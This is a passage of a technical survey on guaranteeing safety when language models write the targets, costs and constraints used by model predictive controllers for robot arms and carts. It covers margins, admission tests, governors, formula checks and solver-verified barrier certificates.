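All of these guarantees assume that the disturbance stays within its bound. If someone knocks the gripper 3 cm sideways and out of the tube, the theorem no longer applies. Engineers can choose a larger bound, but this widens the tube and rules out more tasks. They can also accept a stated probability of violation, as stochastic MPC does. Benders and colleagues note that this makes the plans less conservative but weakens the guarantee.

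### Camera errors, time steps and the rest of the arm

A margin can also cover camera errors, such as the 1 cm in NARRATE's hardware tests. If the gripper must stay at least 5 cm from a mug and the camera error never exceeds 1 cm, it is enough to keep the gripper at least 6 cm from the mug's estimated position. Tumova and colleagues describe a measure called *robustness* that expresses this margin for rules in signal temporal logic. For the rule "always at least 5 cm from the mug", robustness is the smallest distance during the movement minus 5 cm, so a plan with a robustness of 1 cm tolerates a camera error of 1 cm.

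The 1 cm figure is approximate and comes from observations in one laboratory set-up with printed markers on the cubes. The estimated position of a partly hidden object could be further off. An orientation error also causes a larger position error on a longer object. For example, a 3-degree error shifts the estimated position of the far end of a 30 cm tool by 1.6 cm.

Camera errors can make a problem infeasible even when nothing on the table moves. Suppose the cameras place a cube 1 cm too far left in one frame and 1 cm too far right in the next. The constraint jumps by 2 cm, and a plan that was only just valid becomes invalid. If the error never exceeds 1 cm and the cube is stationary, it must lie where the two error ranges overlap. A controller that allows only for positions in the overlap never has to avoid more space than before, so the shifted plan stays valid.

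Another margin can prevent violations between time steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the gripper is never more than 2.5 cm from a position the solver has checked. To keep it 2 cm from a glass at all times, engineers can therefore require 4.5 cm at every step. If the gripper moves in straight lines between steps, 3.2 cm is enough. Shorter steps need smaller margins but leave the solver less time. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) instead proves that the state stays in a safe set at every instant. The proof shows that at each point of the set, the controlled system has at least one possible direction of motion that does not lead out of the set. It assumes that the continuous-time model is correct.

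NARRATE's simple motion model is another source of error because it ignores the gripper's momentum and lets it stop within one step. If the constraints restrict only positions, do not change and allow the gripper to stay still, any valid plan can be extended by holding the gripper where the plan ends. The planner's problem is then recursively feasible without a terminal set. But the real arm has momentum. If the plan includes a sudden stop from 0.5 m/s, and the tracker computes acceleration as 100 times the position error plus 20 times the velocity error (constants chosen for illustration), the gripper overshoots by 1.8 cm even with a perfect model of the arm's dynamics.

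Engineers can limit the planned acceleration or add the overshoot to the margin. Either way, they need a bound on the tracking error that holds for every plan and every load the arm may carry. The elbow and forearm need their own constraints, and the planner needs the arm's joint angles and shape to enforce them.

In the worst case the margins add up, so with 1 cm for the cameras, 2.5 cm for the time steps and 1.8 cm for the overshoot, the planned gripper must stay 5.3 cm further from everything than the original constraint required. An arm carrying a 4 cm cube between two objects 7 cm apart has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so the tightened problem has no solution. The margin also can't apply to an object the robot has to touch. To stack one cube on another, the controller must drop the margin for the lower cube at the end and rely on something else, such as a limit on speed or force,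 to keep the contact gentle.

### Solvers that stop early

The stability proof assumes that the solver finds the best possible plan. For most nonlinear robots it can't, which Rawlings and colleagues call an "unpalatable fact". A typical solver improves a plan step by step and may stop at one that is only better than similar plans. A controller with a deadline may have to interrupt the solver even before that point.

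The shifted plan solves most of this problem. It requires no optimisation and satisfies the constraints, and under the conditions on the cost, its cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken. The controller gives it to the solver as a starting point and accepts a different plan only if that plan also satisfies every constraint and has no higher cost. If time runs out, the robot follows the shifted plan. The textbook shows that this is enough for stability when there is no uncertainty. This result requires a valid first plan, a terminal set and a terminal cost. Without them, the controller may keep the gripper safe but leave it stuck behind a cube.

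Unforeseen events can still leave the robot in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Rawlings and colleagues suggest softening the constraints until the robot can satisfy them again. The robot then always has a command to follow, but the guarantee does not hold while the constraints are softened. For example, the cart 22 cm from the wall would brake as hard as it could and still hit the wall.

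### What a generated formula can break

Engineers usually establish the premises of these theorems before the robot moves, for a cost and constraints they chose themselves. A language model that writes formulas freely can violate any of the premises below, even if each formula matches what the person meant.

| Premise | A generated formula that breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have computed a terminal set for these constraints | "Do not cross this line", written while the arm is moving towards the line | A solution now does not imply a solution at the next step |
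| The solver can find the best plan | "Stay at least 5 cm from the cube", which permits points on either side but not the point midway between them, so the problem is *non-convex* | The solver may miss a valid plan or settle for a poor one |
| The functions have the derivatives that the solver and the design method use | A cost equal to the distance from the target, not squared, which has a kink at the target | The solver may stall there, and the textbook's method for finding a terminal set does not apply |
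| Some plan satisfies all constraints at the start, including the margins | "Keep the grippers exactly 40 cm apart" | Any margin for error leaves no permitted state |
| The cost is zero at the target and grows with distance from it | The pan's cost, which is never zero and is the same for every tilt | The stability proof does not apply, and the pan may end up tilted |

A program can repair some of these faults, for example by replacing "exactly 40 cm" with a range from 38 to 42 cm, which leaves room for a margin of 1 cm. Benders and colleagues handle obstacles by planning inside convex regions that contain only free space, although these regions leave out some of the free space. Missing derivatives are harder to rule out in general, and Ismail and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the language module will produce continuously differentiable functions.

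Engineers can partly compensate for the missing terminal set by requiring every plan to end with the robot at rest, a requirement that does not depend on what the language model wrote. A robot at rest in a permitted position can stay there, so these states form an invariant set for any constraint that restricts only positions. The horizon must be long enough for the robot to brake, which is at least 0.5 seconds for the cart at 1 m/s. This remedy fails if the rule requires movement, such as turning off a stove within ten minutes, or if the permitted positions change before the robot has stopped.

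## What happens when the language model changes the problem during motion

Ending every plan at rest keeps a robot safe only while the permitted positions stay the same, and a new instruction can change them during a movement. Suppose the braking cart is 0.6 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s when a new constraint requires it to stay at least 0.5 m away. The cart needs 0.25 m to stop, but the new limit is only 0.1 m ahead. Even with full braking, it crosses the limit at 0.77 m/s and stops 0.35 m from the wall, so the new problem has no solution.

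Each of the two problems is safe on its own. The old one only forbids touching the wall, and the cart has ample room to avoid it. The new one would have been safe if the cart had been at least 0.75 m away when it took effect. The danger comes from the switch, because the proof of recursive feasibility reuses the previous plan, which satisfied the old constraints but may break the new ones.

### The admission test

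If the cart must keep a margin m from the wall, it can stop in time from any state with d − m ≥ v²/4. When it is 0.6 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, the largest margin it can accept immediately is 0.35 m. The same reasoning gives an *admission test* for any problem the language module writes during motion. The controller accepts the new problem only if the robot's state lies in that problem's feasible invariant set, a set of states from which the robot can satisfy the new constraints indefinitely. Otherwise, the controller keeps the old problem or uses a fallback.

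If every accepted problem passes this test, the robot always satisfies the current constraints, under the usual assumptions about the model and the measurements. The test ensures that a valid first plan exists at each switch, and recursive feasibility ensures that valid plans continue to exist until the next switch.

For constraints on position, the controller can test the current state without computing the invariant set. It tries to solve the new problem with the extra condition that the plan ends at rest in a permitted place. If the solver finds such a plan, the state passes the test. If the solver runs out of time, the controller rejects the new problem, even though a suitable plan may exist, and keeps the old plan, which is still valid.

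The test has to use the state at the moment of the switch. If the cart coasts during a 0.1-second calculation, the largest acceptable margin falls from 0.35 m to 0.25 m. If it brakes fully instead, the margin stays at 0.35 m, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

After a rejection, the controller can keep the old problem or brake, and both choices satisfy the old constraint. If it keeps the old problem, the cart may roll right up to the wall. If it brakes, the cart stops 35 cm from the wall and can then back up 15 cm and adopt the 0.5 m limit. Braking seems the better default when an instruction adds a restriction, because the person has probably noticed a hazard that the old constraints don't cover.

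A new problem that only removes constraints always passes the feasibility test, because the old plan still satisfies it. If the language model omits the constraint that keeps two grippers 40 cm apart, the controller will accept the new problem, and the robot may drop the pan it is holding. The test shows that the robot can satisfy the new problem, but not that the problem correctly represents the task.

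### Changing the target or the cost

Many instructions change only where the robot should go. In classical MPC even this can cause trouble, because engineers build the terminal set around the target, and a new target may be too far away to reach within the horizon. Limon and co-authors solved this in 2008 with *MPC for tracking*. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, a tutorial that Limon co-wrote, explain how it works. Along with the plan, the controller chooses an *artificial reference*, a temporary target where the robot could come to rest. It minimises

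Σ ℓ(x(k) − x′, u(k) − u′) + V(x(N) − x′) + E(y′ − r).

x′ and u′ are the state and input at the artificial reference, y′ is the corresponding position, and r is the target the person asked for. The first two cost terms draw the robot towards the artificial reference, and the last draws the artificial reference towards the real target. The plan must end in a terminal set built around the artificial reference. Since r appears only in the cost, a new target cannot invalidate the old plan.

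The problem therefore stays feasible for any target at any moment, even one inside the wall. The robot then converges to the permitted resting point closest to the request, as measured by E. The original proof assumes an exact linear model and fixed convex constraints, but Krupa and colleagues describe versions for nonlinear robots and bounded disturbances. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) adapts the method to industrial computers with limited processing power.

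In one of the tutorial's examples, a mass can change its speed by at most 0.5 units per step, and the horizon is five steps. Starting from rest, the mass can therefore move at most 3 units and come to a stop within the horizon. If the plan had to end at the target, the problem would have no solution for a target 8 units away. MPC for tracking instead picks a resting point up to 3 units away and moves it forward as the mass advances.

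The system can also accept "go to 0.5 m from the wall" as a target when the cart is 0.6 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s. The cart overshoots to 0.35 m or a little less and then returns. The system can always accept the sentence as a target, but this doesn't guarantee that the cart stays at least 0.5 m away. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the language model treats the sentence as a target or a constraint.

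Changes to the cost are nearly as easy to handle. Krupa and colleagues describe a version that lets the cost's parameters change during operation. The problem stays feasible because the constraints don't change, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

*Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini rewrites a wheeled robot's cost function while the robot drives. The model can write new cost terms, change the reference speed and rate the importance of each term from 0 to 10, but the constraints against hitting people and obstacles stay fixed. For each of six requests, the model wrote a suitable cost function in at least nine of ten trials. A request to keep a safe distance from people also becomes a cost term, so the controller does not guarantee the extra distance.

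The paper's optimisation problem has no terminal set, so the fixed constraints alone do not make it recursively feasible. For example, if the language model responds to "be faster" by raising the cart's reference speed from 1 to 2 m/s, a horizon of 0.5 seconds becomes too short, even though the constraints have not changed. With a suitable terminal condition, the controller would keep the cart below that speed near the wall.

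### Reference and command governors

Engineers who do not want to replace an existing controller can put a *reference governor* in front of it. This program receives the requested target r and passes on a modified target g. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, give the classical rule:

g(k) = g(k−1) + κ · (r(k) − g(k−1)).

At each step, the governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted movement satisfies all constraints if the target then stays at g(k). Suppose a gripper is at rest at 0 cm, its limit is 50 cm, and its controller overshoots by 20% whenever the target jumps. If the requested target is 45 cm, sending it directly would take the gripper to 54 cm. The governor instead sends about 41.7 cm first (κ ≈ 0.93), then 45 cm once the gripper has settled.

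Setting κ to zero keeps the old target, which the governor has already found to be safe. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses this argument to prove that the constraints hold at all times if they can be satisfied with the first target. A *command governor* can choose any target that is safe in the current state, not only those on the line between the old target and the new one. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) extends governors to permitted regions made of several convex pieces, which suits a table with obstacles on it.

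The fallback disappears if the constraints change. If the gripper is holding at 45 cm and the language model lowers the limit to 40 cm, the old target is no longer safe. If the new request is 48 cm, every target available under the classical rule is above the limit.

Oveissi and Goel study a closely related failure. Their controller keeps relearning its model of the machine, so a target that was safe under the old model may not be safe under the new one. Their governor searches all targets in a range and, if none is safe, picks one mainly to keep the predicted violation small. It worked on three simulated systems, but they state they have no proof of feasibility, constraint satisfaction or stability.

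### Switching between problems known in advance

Frequent switching can be harmful even without constraints. Suppose two numbers (a, b) describe how far a robot is from its target. One control rule turns them into (2b, 0), and another turns them into (0, 2a). Either rule alone brings the robot to the target in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the second, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8). If each rule stays in force for a minimum period (the *dwell time*) of two steps, the robot reaches the target.

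*Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (Zhao, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with dwell times, the minimum times between mode switches. The system has a finite number of modes, each with its own linear model and constraints, and the controller does not know when the next switch will come. Engineers compute in advance a set of states from which every mode's optimization problem is solvable. After a switch, the controller plans further ahead than usual and steers the system into this set before the next switch can happen. In one illustration, the horizon starts at five steps and shrinks to two, and the state must enter the set within three steps.

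Suppose the cart's target is 1 m from the wall and the language model can choose only between margins of 0 and 0.5 m. The margin of 0 has just taken effect, and the cart is 0.6 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. If the cart brakes and reverses at 2 m/s², it crosses the 0.5 m line but is back outside it after 0.9 seconds. A dwell time of one second therefore gives the cart enough time to get back before the 0.5 m margin can take effect. If the model could switch after half a second, the cart would still be inside the line.

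Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem stays feasible and that the system converges, provided that it starts in a suitable region and each mode lasts for its dwell time. But engineers have to know every mode in advance, and all modes share a resting point. The result could suit a language model that picks from a list of tested problems. A program can enforce the dwell time by holding back new choices until it ends, although an urgent "stop" has to bypass this delay.

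| Method | New target | New cost weights | New constraints | Newly written formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC for tracking | Always feasible | Feasible, but may not converge | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reference or command governor | Constraints always hold | Not covered if they alter the controller's response | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dwell-time method of Zhao and colleagues | Not covered | Covered if on the menu | Covered if on the menu | Not covered |
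| Admission test | Accepted if feasible | Accepted if feasible | Accepted if feasible | Accepted if feasible; progress not guaranteed |

Rules in temporal logic raise the same problem over a longer period. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) proves that its MPC algorithm satisfies the whole rule if every step is feasible and has positive predicted robustness. Nobody can fully confirm these conditions until the run ends. *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2021) checks beforehand whether a rule is satisfiable, treating the check as a game against events that the robot cannot control, such as a person's behaviour or a sensor failure. The formula must already include those events, so the check does not cover an unanticipated instruction.

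### InstructMPC: language as a forecast

The language model can also forecast disturbances for the controller without changing the target, cost or constraints. *InstructMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) uses it to make these forecasts from messages such as weather reports. The robot's motion follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), where w is the disturbance. The language model gives a probability to each of several known scenarios, and the forecast is the average of their stored disturbances, weighted by these probabilities. Once the real disturbance is known, the system adjusts the language model's parameters.

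Wu and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, the total cost of the run minus the total cost with the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Over T steps, regret grows no faster than √(T log T), so the bound on the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This average bound is about seven times smaller at 10,000 steps than at 100.

The analysis makes strong assumptions, including linear motion, a quadratic cost, and a planning horizon that grows with the logarithm of T. The forecast must also be a linear function of the model's parameters plus a constant, which is at best an approximation for a real language model. The stated rate applies to training at every step with one particular quadratic loss, whereas in the experiments LLaMA-8B was trained in batches with Direct Preference Optimization.

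More importantly for safety, the problem has no constraints on the state or the input. A robot could hit a wall once in 10,000 steps and still have low average regret. The result shows that the language module can learn to give useful forecasts, but showing that the robot avoids the wall requires a separate argument.

### The language model's error as a disturbance

Du and Chan propose a more general approach in their survey. They treat the language model as a slow supervisor that sends a list of parameters θ to a fast controller. These may be targets, weights, constraints or the number of a control mode. The parameters sent at time t_k are the ideal ones plus an error:

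θ(t_k) = θ*(t_k) + δ(t_k), with P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

Here β(ε) is an upper bound on the probability that the error exceeds ε. If the controller's command changes by at most L times any change in θ, an error δ in θ changes the command by at most L‖δ‖. A hallucination then has the same kind of effect on the controller as an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

The next step uses *input-to-state stability*. A system has this property if its distance from the target always satisfies

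‖x(t)‖ ≤ b(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far),

where b shrinks to zero over time and γ grows with the disturbance from γ(0) = 0. Suppose a gripper covers half the remaining distance to its target at each step, and the language model's target is never more than 2 cm off. The command is then off by at most 1 cm. A gripper that starts 20 cm from the right place is at most 20 · 0.5^k + 2 cm away after k steps, so it ends up within about 2 cm.

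Du and Chan also borrow from the theory of control over unreliable networks. They treat the model's response time as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps the last parameters it received. Both analogies are useful, but they can hide a hazard. Suppose a person gives an instruction when the cart is 3.6 m from the wall and could easily obey it. If the language model takes three seconds to write the corresponding 0.5 m constraint, the cart fails the admission test by the time the constraint arrives. Braking as soon as an instruction comes in would avoid this but would cause many unnecessary stops.

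Keeping the old parameters after a failed call is safe only if they still suit the situation. They may not if the lost message was about a child reaching across the table. Failures also tend to come in groups. If 5% of calls failed independently, three in a row would fail about once in 8,000 attempts, but during an outage every call fails. Du and Chan mention Markov models, which can represent such runs of failures.

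In their model, a new call begins only after the previous one finishes, so the response time sets a minimum dwell time. Whether that time is long enough depends on the robot. A system that sends several calls at once would lose this protection.

Du and Chan conclude that the robot inherits a form of stability if the controller is input-to-state stable and the language model's error is bounded. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because designers would have to prove both premises for each system. They regard conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating uncertainty, as the most direct way to bound the language model's error. A probability bound on each call's error is not enough for the deterministic formula above, which depends on the largest error so far. If each call has a 1% chance of exceeding ε, the chance that at least one of 100 independent calls does so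 is 63%.

### Whether a wrong formula has a size

A more basic difficulty is defining ‖δ‖, the size of the language model's error. A target that is 2 cm off has an error of 2 cm, but it is hard to say how large the error is when the model writes d ≤ 0.5 instead of d ≥ 0.5. The formulas differ by one character, but the wrong one requires the cart to enter the zone it should avoid. If the model names the wrong mug, the error in the text is equally small. If it picks mode 3 instead of mode 2, the numerical error is 1, but the numbering of the modes is arbitrary.

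Engineers could instead measure an error by its effect on the command. Motors have limits, so this measure has an upper bound. If the gripper can move at most 5 cm per step, a wrong formula can change the command by at most 10 cm per step, from full speed one way to full speed the other. But the controller can correct at most 5 cm per step, so it can't compensate for a 10 cm disturbance, and the gripper could keep moving the wrong way until it hits something. Although the error is bounded, the loop is not input-to-state stable for disturbances that large.

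A small error in θ can also cause a large change in the command. If a cube is directly between the gripper and its target, moving the cube's estimated position by a millimetre can switch the best path from the left side to the right. The command then jumps, so no constant L exists for that problem.

A language model's output can be treated as a bounded disturbance if the model supplies only numbers within limits set by engineers. In InstructMPC, if no disturbance exceeds W, an averaged forecast can be off by at most 2W, and a tube could cover an error of that size. If the language model supplies targets, MPC for tracking gives a stronger guarantee, because the constraints hold however wrong the target is. Neither argument works for formulas that the language model writes freely, so engineers have to restrict what it can write or check each formula before the controller uses it.

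## Checking what the language model writes before it is used

Engineers can check each formula the language model writes before the controller uses it, but they currently have no practical way to prove that the model never writes a bad one.

### Why engineers check the formula and not the network

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose coefficients, called *parameters*, come from training. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between tools that can prove facts about neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition on its input and a postcondition on its output. For example, the precondition may allow every pixel of a photograph to change slightly, and the postcondition may require the network to still recognise the same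 object.

For a language module, the precondition would have to cover every sentence a person might use to keep the robot away from a mug. The postcondition would have to require that the resulting formula be faithful. Nobody knows how to write either condition mathematically. Engineers could replace the precondition with "any text up to a certain length", but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of such texts grows exponentially with the length, and a tool that can only query the network may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

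Size is the other obstacle. The networks in the 2025 contest ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million, and the largest was an image classifier. Vision transformers share their basic design with language models, but the benchmark for them used deliberately shallow and narrow networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Gemma 3 12B, a small language model by current standards, has about 160,000 times as many. The contest's language benchmark used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A separate network first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs did not cover that step.

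Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that verifying a neural network is NP-complete for a common type of network, so a method that always reaches an answer can need exponential time in the worst case. Limited GPU memory further restricts practical tools. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that tools will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters, though someone would still have to write down each property.

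### What each check proves about a constraint

A single generated constraint is much easier to check because it is a short expression with few variables. Suppose the instruction is "keep the gripper at least 10 cm from the mug". If p is the gripper's position and m the mug's, both in metres, a correct constraint is

0.01 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ 0.

The language model might write one of these instead:

| Formula | What it requires | Check that catches it |
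|---|---|---|
| 0.01 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ | Nothing, because it is incomplete | Grammar |
| 0.1 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ 0 | At least 31.6 cm | Units |
| 0.1/‖p − m‖ − 1 ≤ 0 | At least 10 cm, but undefined at the mug's centre | List of allowed functions |
| 100 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ 0 | At least 10 m | Feasibility |
| ‖p − m‖² − 0.01 ≤ 0 | At most 10 cm | Comparison with an engineers' rule |
| 0.0036 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ 0 | At least 6 cm | None |
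| The correct formula, with the wrong mug's position as m | At least 10 cm from the wrong mug | None |

A *grammar* defines which strings count as formulas. With grammar-constrained output, the software that runs the language model blocks every token that would break the grammar, so the program can always parse a finished formula. A length limit can still cut the formula off, so the program should also check that it is complete. Passing this check does not show that the formula has the intended meaning.

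A *units* check rejects the second formula because it subtracts square metres from metres. The check works only if every constant has a unit, so the model has to write "10 cm" instead of 0.1. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues print a cost term that a units check would have flagged. Their language model wrote it when asked to keep a safe distance from people, and it compares the squared distance to a person with the safe distance itself. With a safe distance of 1.5 m, the threshold would be 1.22 m. The printed term also has a second fault, which a units check would not have flagged. It applies only when the robot is *further* away than the threshold, so it penalises the robot for being far from people instead of for being close. This second fault is probably a misprint, because in simulations with a similar request the robot kept much further from people than it did by default.

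If a *list of allowed functions* contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, every formula the model writes is a polynomial, so the solver can evaluate it at every state and it has all the derivatives the solver needs. This guarantees the smoothness that Ismail and colleagues could not guarantee for NARRATE. However, the model can no longer use division, square roots or "if" conditions. The list also doesn't catch a reversed sign, since a formula with a reversed sign is still a polynomial.

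*Convexity rules* work similarly. A program has a list of convex building blocks and ways to combine them that preserve convexity, and it accepts only formulas built from these. If the cost function is also convex and the motion model is linear, any plan that small changes cannot improve is the best plan overall. But the rules reject the correct mug constraint, which is non-convex like other minimum-distance rules, and accept the reversed one. Engineers can instead keep the gripper on one side of a flat plane 10 cm from the mug, although this also excludes some free space.

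In a *feasibility check*, the solver tries to find one complete plan from the robot's current state. This catches the 10-metre constraint, because no point within the arm's reach is that far from a mug on the table. It also catches constraints that contradict each other. Whether it catches the reversed constraint depends on where the gripper is. If the gripper is 40 cm from the mug, it already violates the formula and the check fails. If the gripper has just put the mug down, the check passes and the constraint then keeps the gripper next to the mug. As with the admission test, a failed check is a reason to reject the formula but does not prove that no plan exists.

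*Interval arithmetic* covers infinitely many states with one calculation. In a cube with 8 cm sides around the mug's centre, each coordinate of p − m is between −0.04 and 0.04, so its square is between 0 and 0.0016 and the sum of the three squares is between 0 and 0.0048. The left side of the correct constraint is therefore at least 0.0052 everywhere in the cube, which proves that the constraint forbids the whole cube. The left side of the reversed constraint is at most −0.0052, so that constraint permits the whole cube.

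Interval arithmetic can fail to prove a true statement because it does not track how quantities depend on each other. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the method treats the two parts as independent and gives −4 to 4. The computed range can be too wide, but it always contains the true range if the program rounds outwards.

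An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Suppose engineers rule that the gripper must never be within 5 cm of a mug's centre. They ask the solver for a position that satisfies the generated constraint but breaks their rule. For the correct constraint, no such position exists, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves this. For the reversed constraint, the solver can return the mug's centre as a counterexample. The 6 cm constraint passes because it implies the engineers' rule, even though it isn't what the person asked for.

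Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLM2Cert* that some solvers can return "δ-satisfiable", which means only that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution. This result neither proves nor refutes the original claim.

If engineers already have a 5 cm rule, they can add it as a fixed constraint, and the gripper will follow it whatever the language model writes. The comparison is still useful as a warning, because a model that reversed one constraint may have misinterpreted the rest of the instruction, including parts for which engineers have no rule.

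*Simulation* tests the whole robot, including things the formula leaves out, such as a spoon in the gripper that could hit the mug. But it covers only the cases engineers run. If a formula is wrong in 1 in 10,000 possible states, 5,000 random samples will miss the fault 61% of the time.

### Narrow and wide interfaces

How much engineers can prove in advance depends on what they let the language model write. The most restrictive designs only let the model choose cost terms from a list and set a few numbers, while the least restrictive, such as NARRATE, let it write any formula.

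In the system built by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the language model can name terms from a standard list, such as following a path or reaching a goal, or write code for a new term if nothing on the list fits. It made no mistakes in 20 trials where the listed terms were enough, and failed twice in 40 trials where it had to write its own. Once it minimised the distance to a person when it should have maximised it, and once it wrote the safe distance as a fixed number that later instructions could not adjust. Two failures are too few to show that writing new terms is riskier than using listed ones, since two failures placed at random among the 60 trials would both fall in those 40 about 44% of the time.

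Narrow interfaces can also produce results that don't match the request. In the same system, a program divides each of the model's importance ratings by their average to get a weight. When asked to make the robot "smoother", the model succeeded in eight of ten trials. In the other two, it raised the smoothness ratings but raised the path-following ratings more. The division can then lower the weights on smoothness. For example, suppose all five ratings start at 5. If the two smoothness ratings rise to 8, the two path-following ratings rise to 10 and the speed rating stays at 5, the average becomes 8.2, and each smoothness weight falls from 1 to 0.98.

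*Templates* lie between the two extremes. An engineer writes the formula for "keep the gripper at least [distance] from [object]", and the language model fills in the blanks. The sign, units and derivatives are then right by construction. With ten objects and whole-centimetre distances from 5 to 30 cm, there are 260 possible constraints and about 2.9 million combinations of three. A computer could test every combination before the robot is used, although it would need interval arithmetic or a similar method to cover every possible position of the objects.

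A template cannot express a requirement that its author didn't foresee, such as keeping a pan level. If the model has no way to report that no template fits, it may force the request into the nearest one. Pershing, Stone and colleagues show this in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, using a small laboratory device with two heaters. Their language model, Gemma 3 12B, turns an operator's request into settings for an MPC controller. When the operator asked for a temperature between 38 and 42 °C and a heater between 20 and 70%, the model produced four valid commands. The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly rose above 42 °C. The interface offered hard limits for heaters but only soft ones for temperatures, so the model could not make the temperature range a hard limit.

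In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the language model describe the set of safe states and leave the rest of the safety calculation to a fixed procedure. They do this because formulas that describe the same safe set can lead to very different behaviour. For example, a common type of safety condition lets a function h fall no faster than its own value per second. If the controller sets a cart's speed and h = d, where d is the distance to a wall in metres, a cart 0.6 m from the wall may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. With h = d³, which is positive in the same states, the limit is 0.2 m/s. Their method avoids this problem by using the probability of staying in the set, which is the same for both formulas. They prove that the expected probability stays above a chosen level if the start is sufficiently safe and the statistical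 model is correct.

| What the model may write | What engineers can prove before any instruction arrives | What is left to check |
|---|---|---|
| Names of cost terms, and ratings | The constraints are fixed, and every cost has a known form | Whether the choice suits the request |
| Values in a template | Every constraint is well formed, with the right sign and units | The object, the number, feasibility, and requests that fit no template |
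| A description of the safe set | The method for staying in the set is sound | Whether the set is the right one |
| Any formula | Almost nothing | Everything |

Letting the language model write a wider range of formulas allows people to ask for more, but engineers then have to do more of the proof after the formula is written. A sensible design would use templates for common safety requirements and allow free-form formulas only in the cost function, where a mistake can spoil the task but cannot override a constraint.

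### An untrusted writer and a trusted checker

Language models can also write the mathematical objects that a safety proof needs. These objects are often hard to find, but checking them is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

A generated constraint usually comes without a terminal set, the set in which every plan must end. Suppose a language model proposes d ≥ v²/5 as the terminal set for the cart that can brake at 2 m/s². At 20 cm from the wall and 1 m/s, the cart is in this set. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, it is 11 cm away at 0.8 m/s, but the formula requires 12.8 cm, so the cart has left the set. A solver can find this counterexample and return it to the model, which might then propose the correct set, d ≥ v²/4.

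*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on *barrier certificates*, functions that prove a system can never become unsafe by separating the states it can reach from the unsafe ones. In the paper's convention, the function is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and the system's motion can never raise its value from zero or below to a positive number. The test set contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and in 68 of them the language model also had to design the controller.

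In *LLM2Cert*, Cao and colleagues extended the method with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their test set of 105 problems also includes proofs of stability.

| Study and model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, GPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Taheri and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Cao and colleagues | 63 of 105 | 81 of 105 |

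In both studies, the full method returns errors and counterexamples to the language model, and Taheri and colleagues also give it solved examples of similar systems. The 90% and 77% success rates are not directly comparable, because Taheri and colleagues replace functions such as sines with polynomial approximations where a solver needs it, while Cao and colleagues accept only proofs of the exact conditions. They also solved eight of the ten systems that the earlier method had failed to solve.

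One of their examples shows how the work is divided. A system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 (Cao and colleagues use the opposite sign convention). The checker had to confirm four statements:

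1. The controller never exceeds the input limits.
2. Every starting state is inside the circle.
3. The unsafe disc is outside it. Its nearest point is 1.83 from the origin.
4. Everywhere on the circle, the motion points inwards.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof for Lean, which found errors in the first two attempts and accepted the third. The third proof shows that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, so the system cannot cross the circle.

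Across the 81 solved problems, SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 statements and Lean proved the other 43. The method solved only 57 problems with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The SMT solvers took seconds on the problems they could handle, but Lean proofs often took minutes. A robot could therefore use this method before a task or while standing still, but not in the middle of a movement.

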